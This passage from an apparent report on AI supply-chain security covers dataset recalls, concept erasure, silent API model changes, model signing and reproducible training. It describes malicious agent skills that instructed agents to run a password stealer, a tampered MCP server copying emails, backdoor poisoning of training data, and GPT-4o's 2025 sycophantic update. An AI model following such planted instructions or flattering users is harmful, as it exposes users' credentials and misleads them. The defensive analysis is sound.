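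Descendants of Stable Diffusion are harder to count than copies. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs for image models that their makers advertised for purposes the hubs prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 4,812 came from the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. About 12% of the 23,947 were still available on another site after the original hub had banned them, which shows that a ban on one hub often fails to remove a model from circulation. The total counts each version and each copy separately. Most of the models are for sexual content, and many imitate copyrighted characters, so the total is weak evidence about child abuse in particular.

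### Why nobody could list the affected products

Cesarano and Monperrus use LAION-5B as their main example of what they call the traceability gap. An artifact is traceable if somebody can list and verify everything that went into it and everything made from it. Withdrawing the affected models, as Stanford recommended, required a list of everything made from LAION-5B. That list did not exist, because no software connected the dataset to the models trained on it.

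They give two reasons why such a list is harder to make for AI than for software. A trained model can have several parents, as merged and distilled models do, and compressed and converted files keep the original model's name.

Ordinary programs also have many dependencies, which weakens the point about parents. But they usually declare them, as the Java packages that relied on Log4j did, while image models rarely declare their training data. Only 26 of the 23,947 models in Wang and colleagues' survey named their training datasets in the field meant for that purpose.

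Stable Diffusion 1.5 was better documented than most. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists the parts of LAION used at each stage of training, and it warns that the model is not fit for products without additional safety measures. Even so, it does not reveal whether the model ever trained on any of the 1,008 pictures. The first stage used the English part of the list, which has about two billion entries. If the batch size on the card applied throughout, that stage processed:

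237,000 steps × 2,048 pictures ≈ 485 million pictures

That stage therefore used at most about a quarter of the English entries. The later stages used smaller selections, such as large pictures or ones a program had rated as attractive. Fewer than half of the matches from Thiel's hashes were in the English part. Only a log of every picture used in training could settle the question, and the card does not include one.

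Documentation has since become worse. The 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes its training data only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may explain this secrecy. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Stanford could find the problem only because LAION published its list and Stability AI disclosed using it. If developers conclude that openness leads to trouble and disclose less, the next recall will be harder.

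Cesarano and Monperrus propose that each supplier sign a statement about what its product was made from, without revealing trade secrets. An ingredient list for each model would help, but somebody would still have to join the lists together.

### Can a model forget?

The developer of a model trained on bad data can retrain it without that data, try to remove the effect with further training, or withdraw the model.

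Retraining is the most reliable method and was feasible here. The model card estimates that the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 24 days on the 256 GPUs used. But a new model would not have replaced the existing copies or the thousands of derivatives. The new training data must also be clean. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) notes that retraining fails to remove a backdoor if some of the poisoned data remains unidentified, and nobody can be sure that a list of known abuse images is complete.

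Machine unlearning, which costs less than retraining, tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model while leaving everything else intact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that most methods for language models fine-tune the model on the data it should forget, often by adjusting the weights to increase its error on that data. Doing this for a model trained on LAION-5B would mean collecting and processing the abuse images, which is a crime in most countries.

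Researchers who work on image generators mostly use a different approach, called concept erasure. They change the model so that it no longer generates certain content, such as nudity or a particular painter's style. This does not require the original pictures, but it does not remove the influence of particular data.

Several studies have tested whether the subject is gone after erasure. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested two well-known erasure methods on objects and found that light fine-tuning brought the objects back in high quality. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then trained a small adapter on Van Gogh-like pictures for 100 steps. After that training, one method went from blocking the style in 99% of tests to blocking it in none, four others blocked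 it in 1.5% to 18.5%, and the sixth, AdvUnlearn, dropped from 92% to 72.5%.

In those experiments, the new training could have taught the model the subject again. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did not change the weights or the prompts. It used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded much less to a subject after erasure than in the original model, then added the missing signals back while the edited model generated images.

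The results depended on the subject. Bicycles came back in every test with four of the five erasure methods tried on them, and nudity came back in 48% to 77% of tests, depending on the method. Random signals of the same size brought nudity back in at most 6% of tests. Monet's style never returned with any of the six methods. Some of the recovered pictures contained only textures or parts of the subject. The experiment shows that a model can pass the usual test, in which it no longer draws the subject when asked, and still be easily made to draw it again. It does not prove that the subject was still in the weights, because the added signals came from the original model and may have supplied some of the missing knowledge.

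Unlearning does no better as a general remedy for poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) tested it in the easiest case, on image classifiers whose owners already knew which examples were poisoned, and the results still varied widely with the type of attack and the amount of poison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes current methods for language models as fragile.

Erasure can still be useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers, where customers cannot retrain it or access its internal activity. It is a weak fix for a model that anyone can download, because anyone can also undo the erasure. Filtering the material out before training seems to last longer. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites research in which models trained on filtered data were harder to fine-tune back towards the unwanted behaviour.

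### Who has to be told, and who pays

After the recall, LAION could reach the users of its dataset only through a public notice. People now have to state their affiliation to get Re-LAION-5B, so LAION could contact them directly, but it still would not know who uses the models they train.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that because so many organisations are involved in collecting data, training models and building applications, it is hard to decide who is responsible for a failure and who should be liable. Two European laws partly settle this.

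Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models up-to-date information, including the type and origin of the training data. Providers must also publish a summary of what each model was trained on. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

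A company that builds on a model could use this information to check whether a recalled dataset went into it, if the provider described the data precisely enough. But the documentation would not alert the company to a recall. The duty begins with the model's provider, so it would not have required LAION to warn Stability AI. Providers of free and open-source models have to publish the summary, but they are exempt from giving the information to companies downstream unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has to document only its own changes.

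The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, governs compensation. It covers products put on the market after that date and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and harm includes medically recognised psychological injury. If a component caused the defect, its manufacturer can also be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

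If a company launches an image app in 2027 that contains an old copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a defect in the model could injure somebody. The volunteer who uploaded the copy would probably owe nothing, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. LAION would probably owe nothing either, because the directive does not count information as a product. The company that sold the app would have to pay if a court found the app defective, although it knows less about the training data than anyone else in the chain. The court might not find a defect if a user caused the harm by deliberately misusing the app.

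The directive may also make secrecy less attractive. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that suppliers hide the origins of their models partly because disclosure could increase their liability. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, can presume that the product was defective.

Businesses get little help from the directive, because only individuals can claim and lost profits are not covered. A firm that has to withdraw its product because of a recalled model depends on its contract with the supplier for compensation. If it downloaded the model for free, the licence usually rules out any claim.

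## Models and tools that change after the customer has tested them

Runway could not withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 from circulation because so many people had copies. But many companies that build on AI never hold a copy of their model. Their programs send text to the provider's computers through an interface called an API and receive an answer, so the provider can replace the model for every customer at once. A customer who tested the old model may not know it has changed.

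Changing a model can break a product because customers fit the rest of the product to one model's habits. Suppose an online shop uses a model to sort its email. The developers reword the prompt until the model reliably answers with a single word, such as "refund", and write a program that forwards the email to the department of that name. They add a filter for the mistakes this model tends to make, and test everything on a few hundred old emails. If a new model answers "This looks like a refund request", the answer is correct, but the program can't forward the email because no department has that name.

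### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence of such a change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In one test, the models were told to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

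When told to think step by step, GPT-4 wrote out its steps in March, using 638 characters on average. In June it ignored the instruction and averaged about four characters, enough only for a yes or no. The instruction had added 24 percentage points to its March score but added almost nothing in June. The June version also called nearly every number composite, meaning not prime. Half the numbers were composite, so always giving that answer would score about 50%.

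The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its more dramatic fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can get full marks on such a test by always guessing "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when the March version wrote out its steps, it listed the possible divisors without trying them. They concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour and that the study gave no evidence that it had lost ability.

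The March version's 84% on the mixed set of numbers seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two teams chose their composite numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that recognised the easy composites and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

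Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about ability, but they add that a change in a model's behavior can harm a customer as much as a loss of ability. In the study's programming test, the June version of GPT-4 often put extra text around its code. Even if the code was correct, a product that ran the whole answer as a program would have stopped working.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

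On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default version of GPT-4o but kept the name. OpenAI did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost any idea. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

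A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed the problem to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

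The new version generally scored well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, so users' preference for flattery, which had probably caused the problem, also helped to hide it. Although some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, even though its published rules for its models discourage flattery.

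By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began rolling everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI moved free users back first, then paying users.

OpenAI's repair reached users faster than any software repair described so far, because OpenAI had a single service to change and still had the earlier weights. Vulnerable copies of Log4j, by contrast, are still in circulation after five years. However, users had to wait for OpenAI to decide to act. Willison (2025), a software developer, likened OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. It was less precise than such reports can be, because engineers could identify the lines of code behind Log4Shell, while OpenAI could only list training changes that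 "may have played a part".

### Tools altered after approval

The tools a model uses can also change after testing. AI agents often reach outside services through MCP servers, small programs that follow a shared standard for connecting models to tools. In September 2025 Koi Security reported that someone had copied the email company Postmark's official server and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the next added one line that secretly sent the package's developer a copy of every email.

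Koi Security's claim that the tool had become part of developers' daily work is doubtful, because The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer released the altered version on 17 September, two days after first uploading the package. The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total.

A larger case involved skills, which are written instructions that teach an agent to do a particular task. People can install them through skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a group of skills that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. When the skills appeared on the registry on 5 July 2026, they were exact copies of the genuine ones, so anyone who read them would have found nothing wrong. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and keys. The skills were eighth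 on the registry's trending list that day and kept trending through the month.

By 2 August the registry listed more than 1.7 million installs. This total combines several skills that people probably often installed together. Individual skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, so 300,000 is a better guess at how often someone installed the group. The number of users is still uncertain because one person can install a skill many times, and Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data.

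The same attacker put the password stealer into two packages on PyPI. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The altered skills lasted 22 days, until Zenity Labs reported them and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of the report. The PyPI packages were probably caught sooner because several security companies routinely scan new packages there. A skill is short and written in ordinary language, so in principle it is much easier to check than a model.

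Removing the malicious skills from the registry did not delete the copies already installed on users' machines. Users had to delete those themselves, and anyone whose agent had run the program also had to replace the stolen passwords, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

A registry could reduce the risk by recording a hash of each skill and asking users to approve any change. This would not stop a skill that, like the fake Privacy Filter, relies on an outside web page its owner can rewrite. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration of this trick, which its makers say reached about 26,000 agents.

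### Couplings that no file records

Cesarano and Monperrus call these problems the versioning gap. They say a system has versioning if its operator can fix every part at a known version, be sure those versions work together, and return to any earlier combination. A lockfile does much of this for the photograph tool. An AI product also has couplings that no file records, meaning pairs of parts that work only together. An adapter needs its original model, and a prompt written for one model's style of answer may not suit another's.

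The link between a search index and its embedding model is harder to see. Assistants that look up help pages, as Fin does, commonly use an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers, so that pages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index stores these lists. When a customer asks a question, the model converts it the same way, and the system retrieves the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

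Suppose an embedding model turns each page into a list of two numbers. The old model gives pages about refunds (1, 0) and pages about delivery (0, 1). The new model does the reverse. If the operator installs it without rebuilding the index, a question about refunds becomes (0, 1), and the system returns pages about delivery. Nothing crashes, because (0, 1) is a valid list. The operator would see an error only if the new model produced lists of a different length.

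Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole system that would record which index belongs with which embedding model and which prompt with which model. A company could write one today for the parts it controls. They consider a model behind an API the hardest case. If the provider changes it, they write, the customer cannot go back to the old version, because "no version selector exists" and the provider no longer runs it.

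### Dated versions and their retirement

The study they cite does not support this claim. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI offered both through its API. But OpenAI kept such versions available for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained.

Providers now tell customers much more about model versions. Anthropic says that each model name refers to one fixed set of weights and settings, which it never updates under that name. Some of its older models also have a short name that points to the latest dated version. OpenAI puts dates in many of its model names. Both companies publish retirement dates, OpenAI in its developer documentation and Anthropic in *Model deprecations*. The table shows five versions that were recently retired or soon will be, with lifetimes counted from the date in each version's name.

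| Version | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
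| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |

A customer can pin a model version, usually for a year or more. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal reasons require less, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seem to belong in that group. Anthropic promises 60 days. Requests to a retired model return an error, so the customer at least finds out.

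A provider can automatically switch customers who do not pin a version to a newer one. Google Cloud, for example, offers Gemini model names that automatically point to the newest stable version. People who use a chatbot directly depend on the provider's choice of default model, as ChatGPT users did in April 2025.

Pinning a package protects a customer better than pinning a model, because the customer can keep the package file. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available. The company has promised to preserve the weights, but customers cannot use weights in storage. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A provider can also close a model to new customers before retiring it. In September 2026,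 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so an outside auditor without an old account could no longer test the model that a client was running.

When a provider retires a model, it also retires the versions customers fine-tuned from it. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI will lose its version on 14 January 2027. To fine-tune a replacement there, it would have to submit the job before 6 January, when OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs.

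Customers also cannot check that a pinned model has stayed the same. A package manager calculates the hash of the file it receives, but an API customer receives only answers and has to trust the provider. Customers can send the same questions every day and look for changes, but these are hard to detect because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues reduced the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into each answer. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so its customers now have to ask each question many times and compare the averages.

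Customers can therefore choose a version, contrary to what Cesarano and Monperrus claim, but the two are right that the provider alone decides how long it lasts. They suggest contracts in which the provider binds itself to a particular version with a cryptographic record of it. Such a contract would help a hospital or bank that must be able to repeat an old result, but few small customers could negotiate one.

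### Three changes in one fortnight

Even a team that controls every part may struggle to tell which one caused a problem. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the observability gap. They imagine an assistant whose answers get worse over two weeks in which the team rebuilt the search index after updating the embedding model, tightened a filter, and edited the system prompt. The assistant still replies promptly and reports no errors, so the team's dashboards look normal. The team may learn of the problem only from complaints, by which time it may have changed other things.

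Undoing changes one at a time can mislead a team about the cause of a problem. Suppose the edited prompt produces longer replies and the tightened filter blocks long replies. Undoing either change fixes the problem, so a team that starts with the prompt will blame the prompt and keep the filter, which will block the next long reply too. Three changes can be kept or undone in eight different combinations. OpenAI's flattery problem also seems to have come from an interaction between changes, since each had looked good separately.

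Small declines also take a lot of work to measure. To distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 77% by the usual statistical standards, a team would have to grade about 3,000 answers from each version. Yet that three-point decline would mean 300 more bad answers for every 10,000 questions.

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, index and filter that produced it, and watching for shifts in measures such as answer length or how often the model refuses. If a team made changes on the 3rd, 7th and 11th and answers got worse on the 11th, it could use the labels to identify the last change, alone or combined with an earlier one, as the likely cause. Cesarano and Monperrus say the mainstream software for running models offers neither feature. A company could label its own parts, but not changes the provider had not disclosed.

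Ordinary software can also fail silently, though they say that it "fails loudly" by contrast. Log4j's dangerous feature raised no error for eight years. But programmers have an advantage once they suspect a fault. They can usually run the old and new versions on the same input, see exactly where the results differ, and read the lines that changed.

### How online software services differ

Companies have long depended on online services, such as payment services, that also change without notice. Customers hold no copy of the software and cannot stop an update. Providers of these services have learned to keep their interfaces stable, and AI companies have copied the practice. Anthropic requires every request to name an API version, which is separate from the model version. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in a new API version, and programs that use the setting with that version get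 an error.

A stable interface helps customers of a payment service more than customers of an AI model, because the payment service's documentation also defines a correct result. If the service charges the wrong amount, the customer can show that it is faulty. GPT-4's shorter answers in June 2023 broke no documented promise, so customers who relied on the longer ones had no documentation to show that the model was faulty. Willison (2023) records telling a journalist that year that the lack of release notes might be the biggest part of the story. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT, but customers cannot learn from an announcement how a changed model will respond to their own prompts.

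Customers have to run tests to find out whether a model has changed, and the provider may run the testing tools as well. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the services that stored customers' prompts and ran their tests on 30 November. Customers who had copies of their prompts and tests could move them elsewhere. A company that also wants to keep the same model can run an open-weight one, check the file's hash and use it for as long as it likes, but nobody will repair it overnight as OpenAI repaired GPT-4o.

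## Signatures, training records and ingredient lists: what they prove for a model

A company that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model can check the file's hash to confirm that the model has not changed since the download, but a matching hash is no evidence that the model was safe when its maker published it.

Suppose an honest company trains a model on its own cluster. During training, an attacker breaks in and slips 250 poisoned documents into the text on its way to the GPUs. The company's stored dataset and code are unchanged, but the finished weights contain a backdoor. Unaware of this, the company signs the weights and publishes a signed record of how it trained them, along with an ingredient list. Cesarano and Monperrus use a similar case. It is a fair test of these protections because the company has followed good practice.

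### Signatures

A model usually consists of many files, such as weights, settings and a vocabulary, and customers would find it tedious to check a separate signature for each. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry group behind Sigstore, introduced a common format for signing them together. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format. The maker can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key or Sigstore's short-lived keys.

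The customer's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. If they match, nobody has changed the files since the maker signed them, so the customer doesn't have to trust the model hub. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, users had to rely on the company's own finding that the public models were unchanged, which users of signed models could have checked for themselves.

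The imagined model would pass this check, because the attacker changed it before the company signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises makers to sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could otherwise swap the weights before publication. OpenSSF points out that nothing on a hub shows whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. An early signature would prove that the upload is the model the training cluster produced, but not that it is the model the company intended.

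CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a model's weights were faulty, the company's signature would prove that it had published them. Under the EU's revised liability rules, an injured person would not need to show negligence.

Many people also never run the files that the maker signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own computers typically use a compressed version, often made by somebody else. The maker's signature does not cover that version. Whoever compressed it can sign it, but their signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor.

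Signing is more common than it was in 2024, though still far from routine. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has built signing into its publishing process, and every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried a signature in the OpenSSF format. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload, so developers would not have to manage keys, which put many of them off signing on Hugging Face. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai still described the field as being in the middle of adopting signing.

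### Signed training records

A training record covers the process as well as the files. CoSAI describes its general form as a statement by a named party that it made model X by following process P with inputs I. The in-toto format gives these statements a standard structure, and SLSA sets requirements for the system that writes them. The record could contain hashes of the dataset, code and finished weights, and the name of the training cluster.

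In the imagined case, every hash in the record would be correct, but the record would omit the 250 documents because the company's software had no information about them. A cluster run to SLSA's Level 3, which requires a hardened build service, would have been harder to break into. But the level describes how the maker set up the service, and the customer cannot tell from it whether somebody broke in anyway.

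CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide would have to compromise several systems, such as the one that makes the model and the one that issues the signing keys. That is true of an attacker who has to forge a record, but the imagined attacker doesn't need to, because the company's own signing system signs the false record without detecting that it is false.

Training records are more useful once someone has discovered an attack. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that after an attack on a training platform, a company could use its records to quickly identify which models to examine and retrain. The records could also identify models trained with a version of a framework later found to have a mathematical bug. Without them, the company might have to suspect every model it had trained that year.

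Few models come with records of this kind. Maruseac and colleagues described training-data sources as something to add to the OpenSSF format later, and CoSAI was still describing signed training records as a future feature in September 2025. CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, a maker signs its model. At the second, it links that signature to those of the models and other parts the model came from. At the third, it adds structured details that a customer's software can check automatically. NVIDIA's signatures seem to be at the first level. Liu and Tsai mention a proposal at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, for recording a model's history, but it is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard.

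### Ingredient lists

An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials with details of models and datasets. Ngo, of Microsoft, lists its main contents as the origin of the datasets; the model's identity, design, training settings and licence; the software used to train it; and the hashes of its files. The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for this information. Ngo recommends making a new AI bill of materials after preparing the data, after training, at release and whenever the model changes.

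Ngo also writes that signing such a list makes it tamper-proof and provides a verifiable statement about the integrity of a model's inputs. But the signature proves only that nobody has changed the list. The list's accuracy still depends on what its maker knows, so the imagined company would list the dataset it meant to use.

Even an accurate ingredient list would not be enough for a customer to detect a problem, because scanners have few recorded model flaws to compare it with. The list would be most useful when a dataset is recalled, as LAION-5B was.

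Adoption of ingredient lists is limited. Ngo writes that the tools for producing them automatically are underdeveloped, and that published models' documentation pages follow no standard and often lack details of the software used. A list for a closed model may contain little more than the vendor's name, the version and a file hash. A customer can make a list for a downloaded model by analysing its files and documentation, but much of it will repeat what the maker published, which is often little.

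### The verifiability gap

Signatures, training records and ingredient lists all depend on trusting the model's producer. Cesarano and Monperrus call a model verifiable if someone can confirm that it is what its producer claims without trusting the producer or the systems that stored and transported it. Reproducible builds make this possible for software, because an outsider can rebuild the program and compare the hashes.

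Repeating a training run usually produces different weights, even if nobody has tampered with either run, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can vary. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

- Starting with the large number: 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
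- Starting with the small numbers: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits, but a training run adds up a huge quantity of numbers, in an order that can depend on how many GPUs share the work and which part of a chip finishes first.

If a customer repeated the imagined company's training on clean machines and got different weights, the mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because an honest run would probably have produced one too. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto "relocate" the gap rather than close it. The customer has to trust whoever signed the training record instead of the file, and an attacker who controls the training cluster can get a valid record for a poisoned model.

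### Software is not fully reproducible either

Ordinary software also falls short of this ideal. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come out identical in the project's rebuild tests. Debian's developers took about a decade to get that far, and other projects may not have made the same effort. Customers benefit only if somebody does the rebuilding, and even a rebuild would have missed the XZ Utils backdoor, because it was already in the source files.

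Two software builds are still easier to compare than two trained models. Builds often differ only in details such as timestamps, which developers can remove without affecting how the program works. Trained models differ in their weights, so developers can't remove the differences without changing the models. Engineers can also find the parts that differ between two builds and work out the cause, but they can't do this by comparing two sets of weights.

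### Training that gives the same weights twice

Recent work has weakened Cesarano and Monperrus's premise more than this comparison with software does. Donaghy and colleagues made the whole pretraining of Open-1B repeatable by fixing the order of additions in every sum. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a fixed order.

Their method relies on 4-bit training, in which each number can take only a few values, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, multiplied by a scale that it shares with 31 neighbours. Products of such numbers need few digits, so the computer can usually add them without rounding. In the example above, a computer that kept four digits would get 100.8 in either order. CertiSum checks whether a sum is certain to fit in the available digits and, if not, recalculates it with a slower exact method. In a 200-step test on an 8-billion-parameter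 model, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results would have fitted.

The systems differ in how much can change between two runs without affecting the weights, as Rhyner and colleagues' comparison shows:

| System | Weights stay identical across | Running time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software | Repeat runs on the same set-up | 1.02 times |
| CertiSum | Repeat runs, different ways of dividing the work, and NVIDIA and AMD chips | 1.12 to 1.77 times |
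| Open-1B's method | Repeat runs and different kinds of hardware | 5.2 to 6.8 times |

Rhyner and colleagues compared CertiSum with ordinary 4-bit training, but they compared Open-1B's method with the more common 16-bit training. With larger inputs, CertiSum was faster than the 16-bit training they ran themselves. However, they tested whether the results were identical for only 200 steps, while Open-1B's training run had 80,957.

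Companies also have commercial reasons to make training repeatable. An engineer looking for a bug in a long run needs to know whether two results differ because of the bug or because of rounding. *OpGuard*, a University of Michigan and ByteDance project by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, finds such errors in commercial training by matching runs bit for bit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic end to end. Repeatable training is therefore likely to spread even if customers don't ask for it.

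Even with repeatable software, an outsider needs the same data, code and settings to check a training run, and DeepSeek, like most makers of open-weight models, does not publish all of these. The outsider also needs compatible hardware or a way to imitate it. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports a program that reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, if the auditor knows which GPU the maker used. This method would not slow the maker's training, but matrix multiplication is only part of a training run.

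### How much would somebody have to repeat?

If training is repeatable, an auditor could catch the attack on the imagined model. The company would publish a hash of the model's state after each step, as Gensyn did for Open-1B. An auditor who replayed an affected step with the declared data would get a different hash, because that data does not include the poisoned documents.

A maker that used CertiSum and then repeated the entire training run on an independent cluster would pay about 2.2 to 3.5 times the cost of one ordinary run. Checking a random sample of steps costs much less, but how well it works depends on how the attacker spread the tampering across them.

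Suppose the run has as many steps as Open-1B's, the 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, and an auditor replays 1,000 steps, or about 1.2% of the run. The chance that at least one poisoned document falls in the replayed steps is:

1 − (1 − 1,000/80,957)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.955

Open-1B's training took 48 GPUs nearly 28 days, so replaying 1,000 steps at the same speed would take about 400 GPU-hours, or 16 days on one GPU. A large customer could afford that for a model of this size.

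An attacker who controls the cluster could instead write the backdoor directly into the weights between two steps. Only one step would then fail the check, and the same 1,000 replays would have a 1.2% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of catching it, auditors would have to replay 95% of the run. Dividing the steps among volunteers, as Donaghy and colleagues plan, is plausible for a small public model, but much less plausible for a model that only a few companies have the hardware to train.

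The company that trained a model is better placed than any customer to verify how it was trained. It already has the data and code, and it could replay the training run on a separate cluster before signing the result, although this would still not detect poisoned examples in the declared data.

### Checking the steps that do repeat

Cesarano and Monperrus think it is most practical to verify a model's history in pieces. Preparing the data, converting file formats and compressing the finished weights can all give identical results each time, so an outsider could repeat these steps and compare hashes. The customer would then have to take only the training step on trust.

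Liu and Tsai checked whether compressed models come with enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no suitable files. None of the other 198 recorded enough, mainly because the GGUF format has no field for the computer and compiler used. Only 19 of the models' pages named the version of the compression software.

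Liu and Tsai were able to reproduce most of the compressed model files they tested. They chose four repositories that disclosed their inputs and tried to recreate eight files. From the published information alone, they failed to match any of the files in the most popular format. They then supplied two missing details: a recipe giving the precision of each part of the model, and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five on Arm processors. Changing the compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by the usual measure.

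This part of the gap would therefore be easy to close. A customer who could repeat the compression would not have to trust whoever did it. But repeating it would not reveal the imagined attack, since an honest compression of a backdoored model would also match. Liu and Tsai explicitly exclude malicious original weights from their claims.

### Approximate checks and secure hardware

An auditor could also repeat the training and check whether the new weights match the published ones within normal variation. Cesarano and Monperrus call this promising, but a backdoor may change the weights by less than the variation the auditor allows. Donaghy and colleagues raise this objection to existing statistical checks, noting that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. In Liu and Tsai's experiments on compressed files, a statistical test caught random tampering above a certain amount but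 missed a carefully targeted change.

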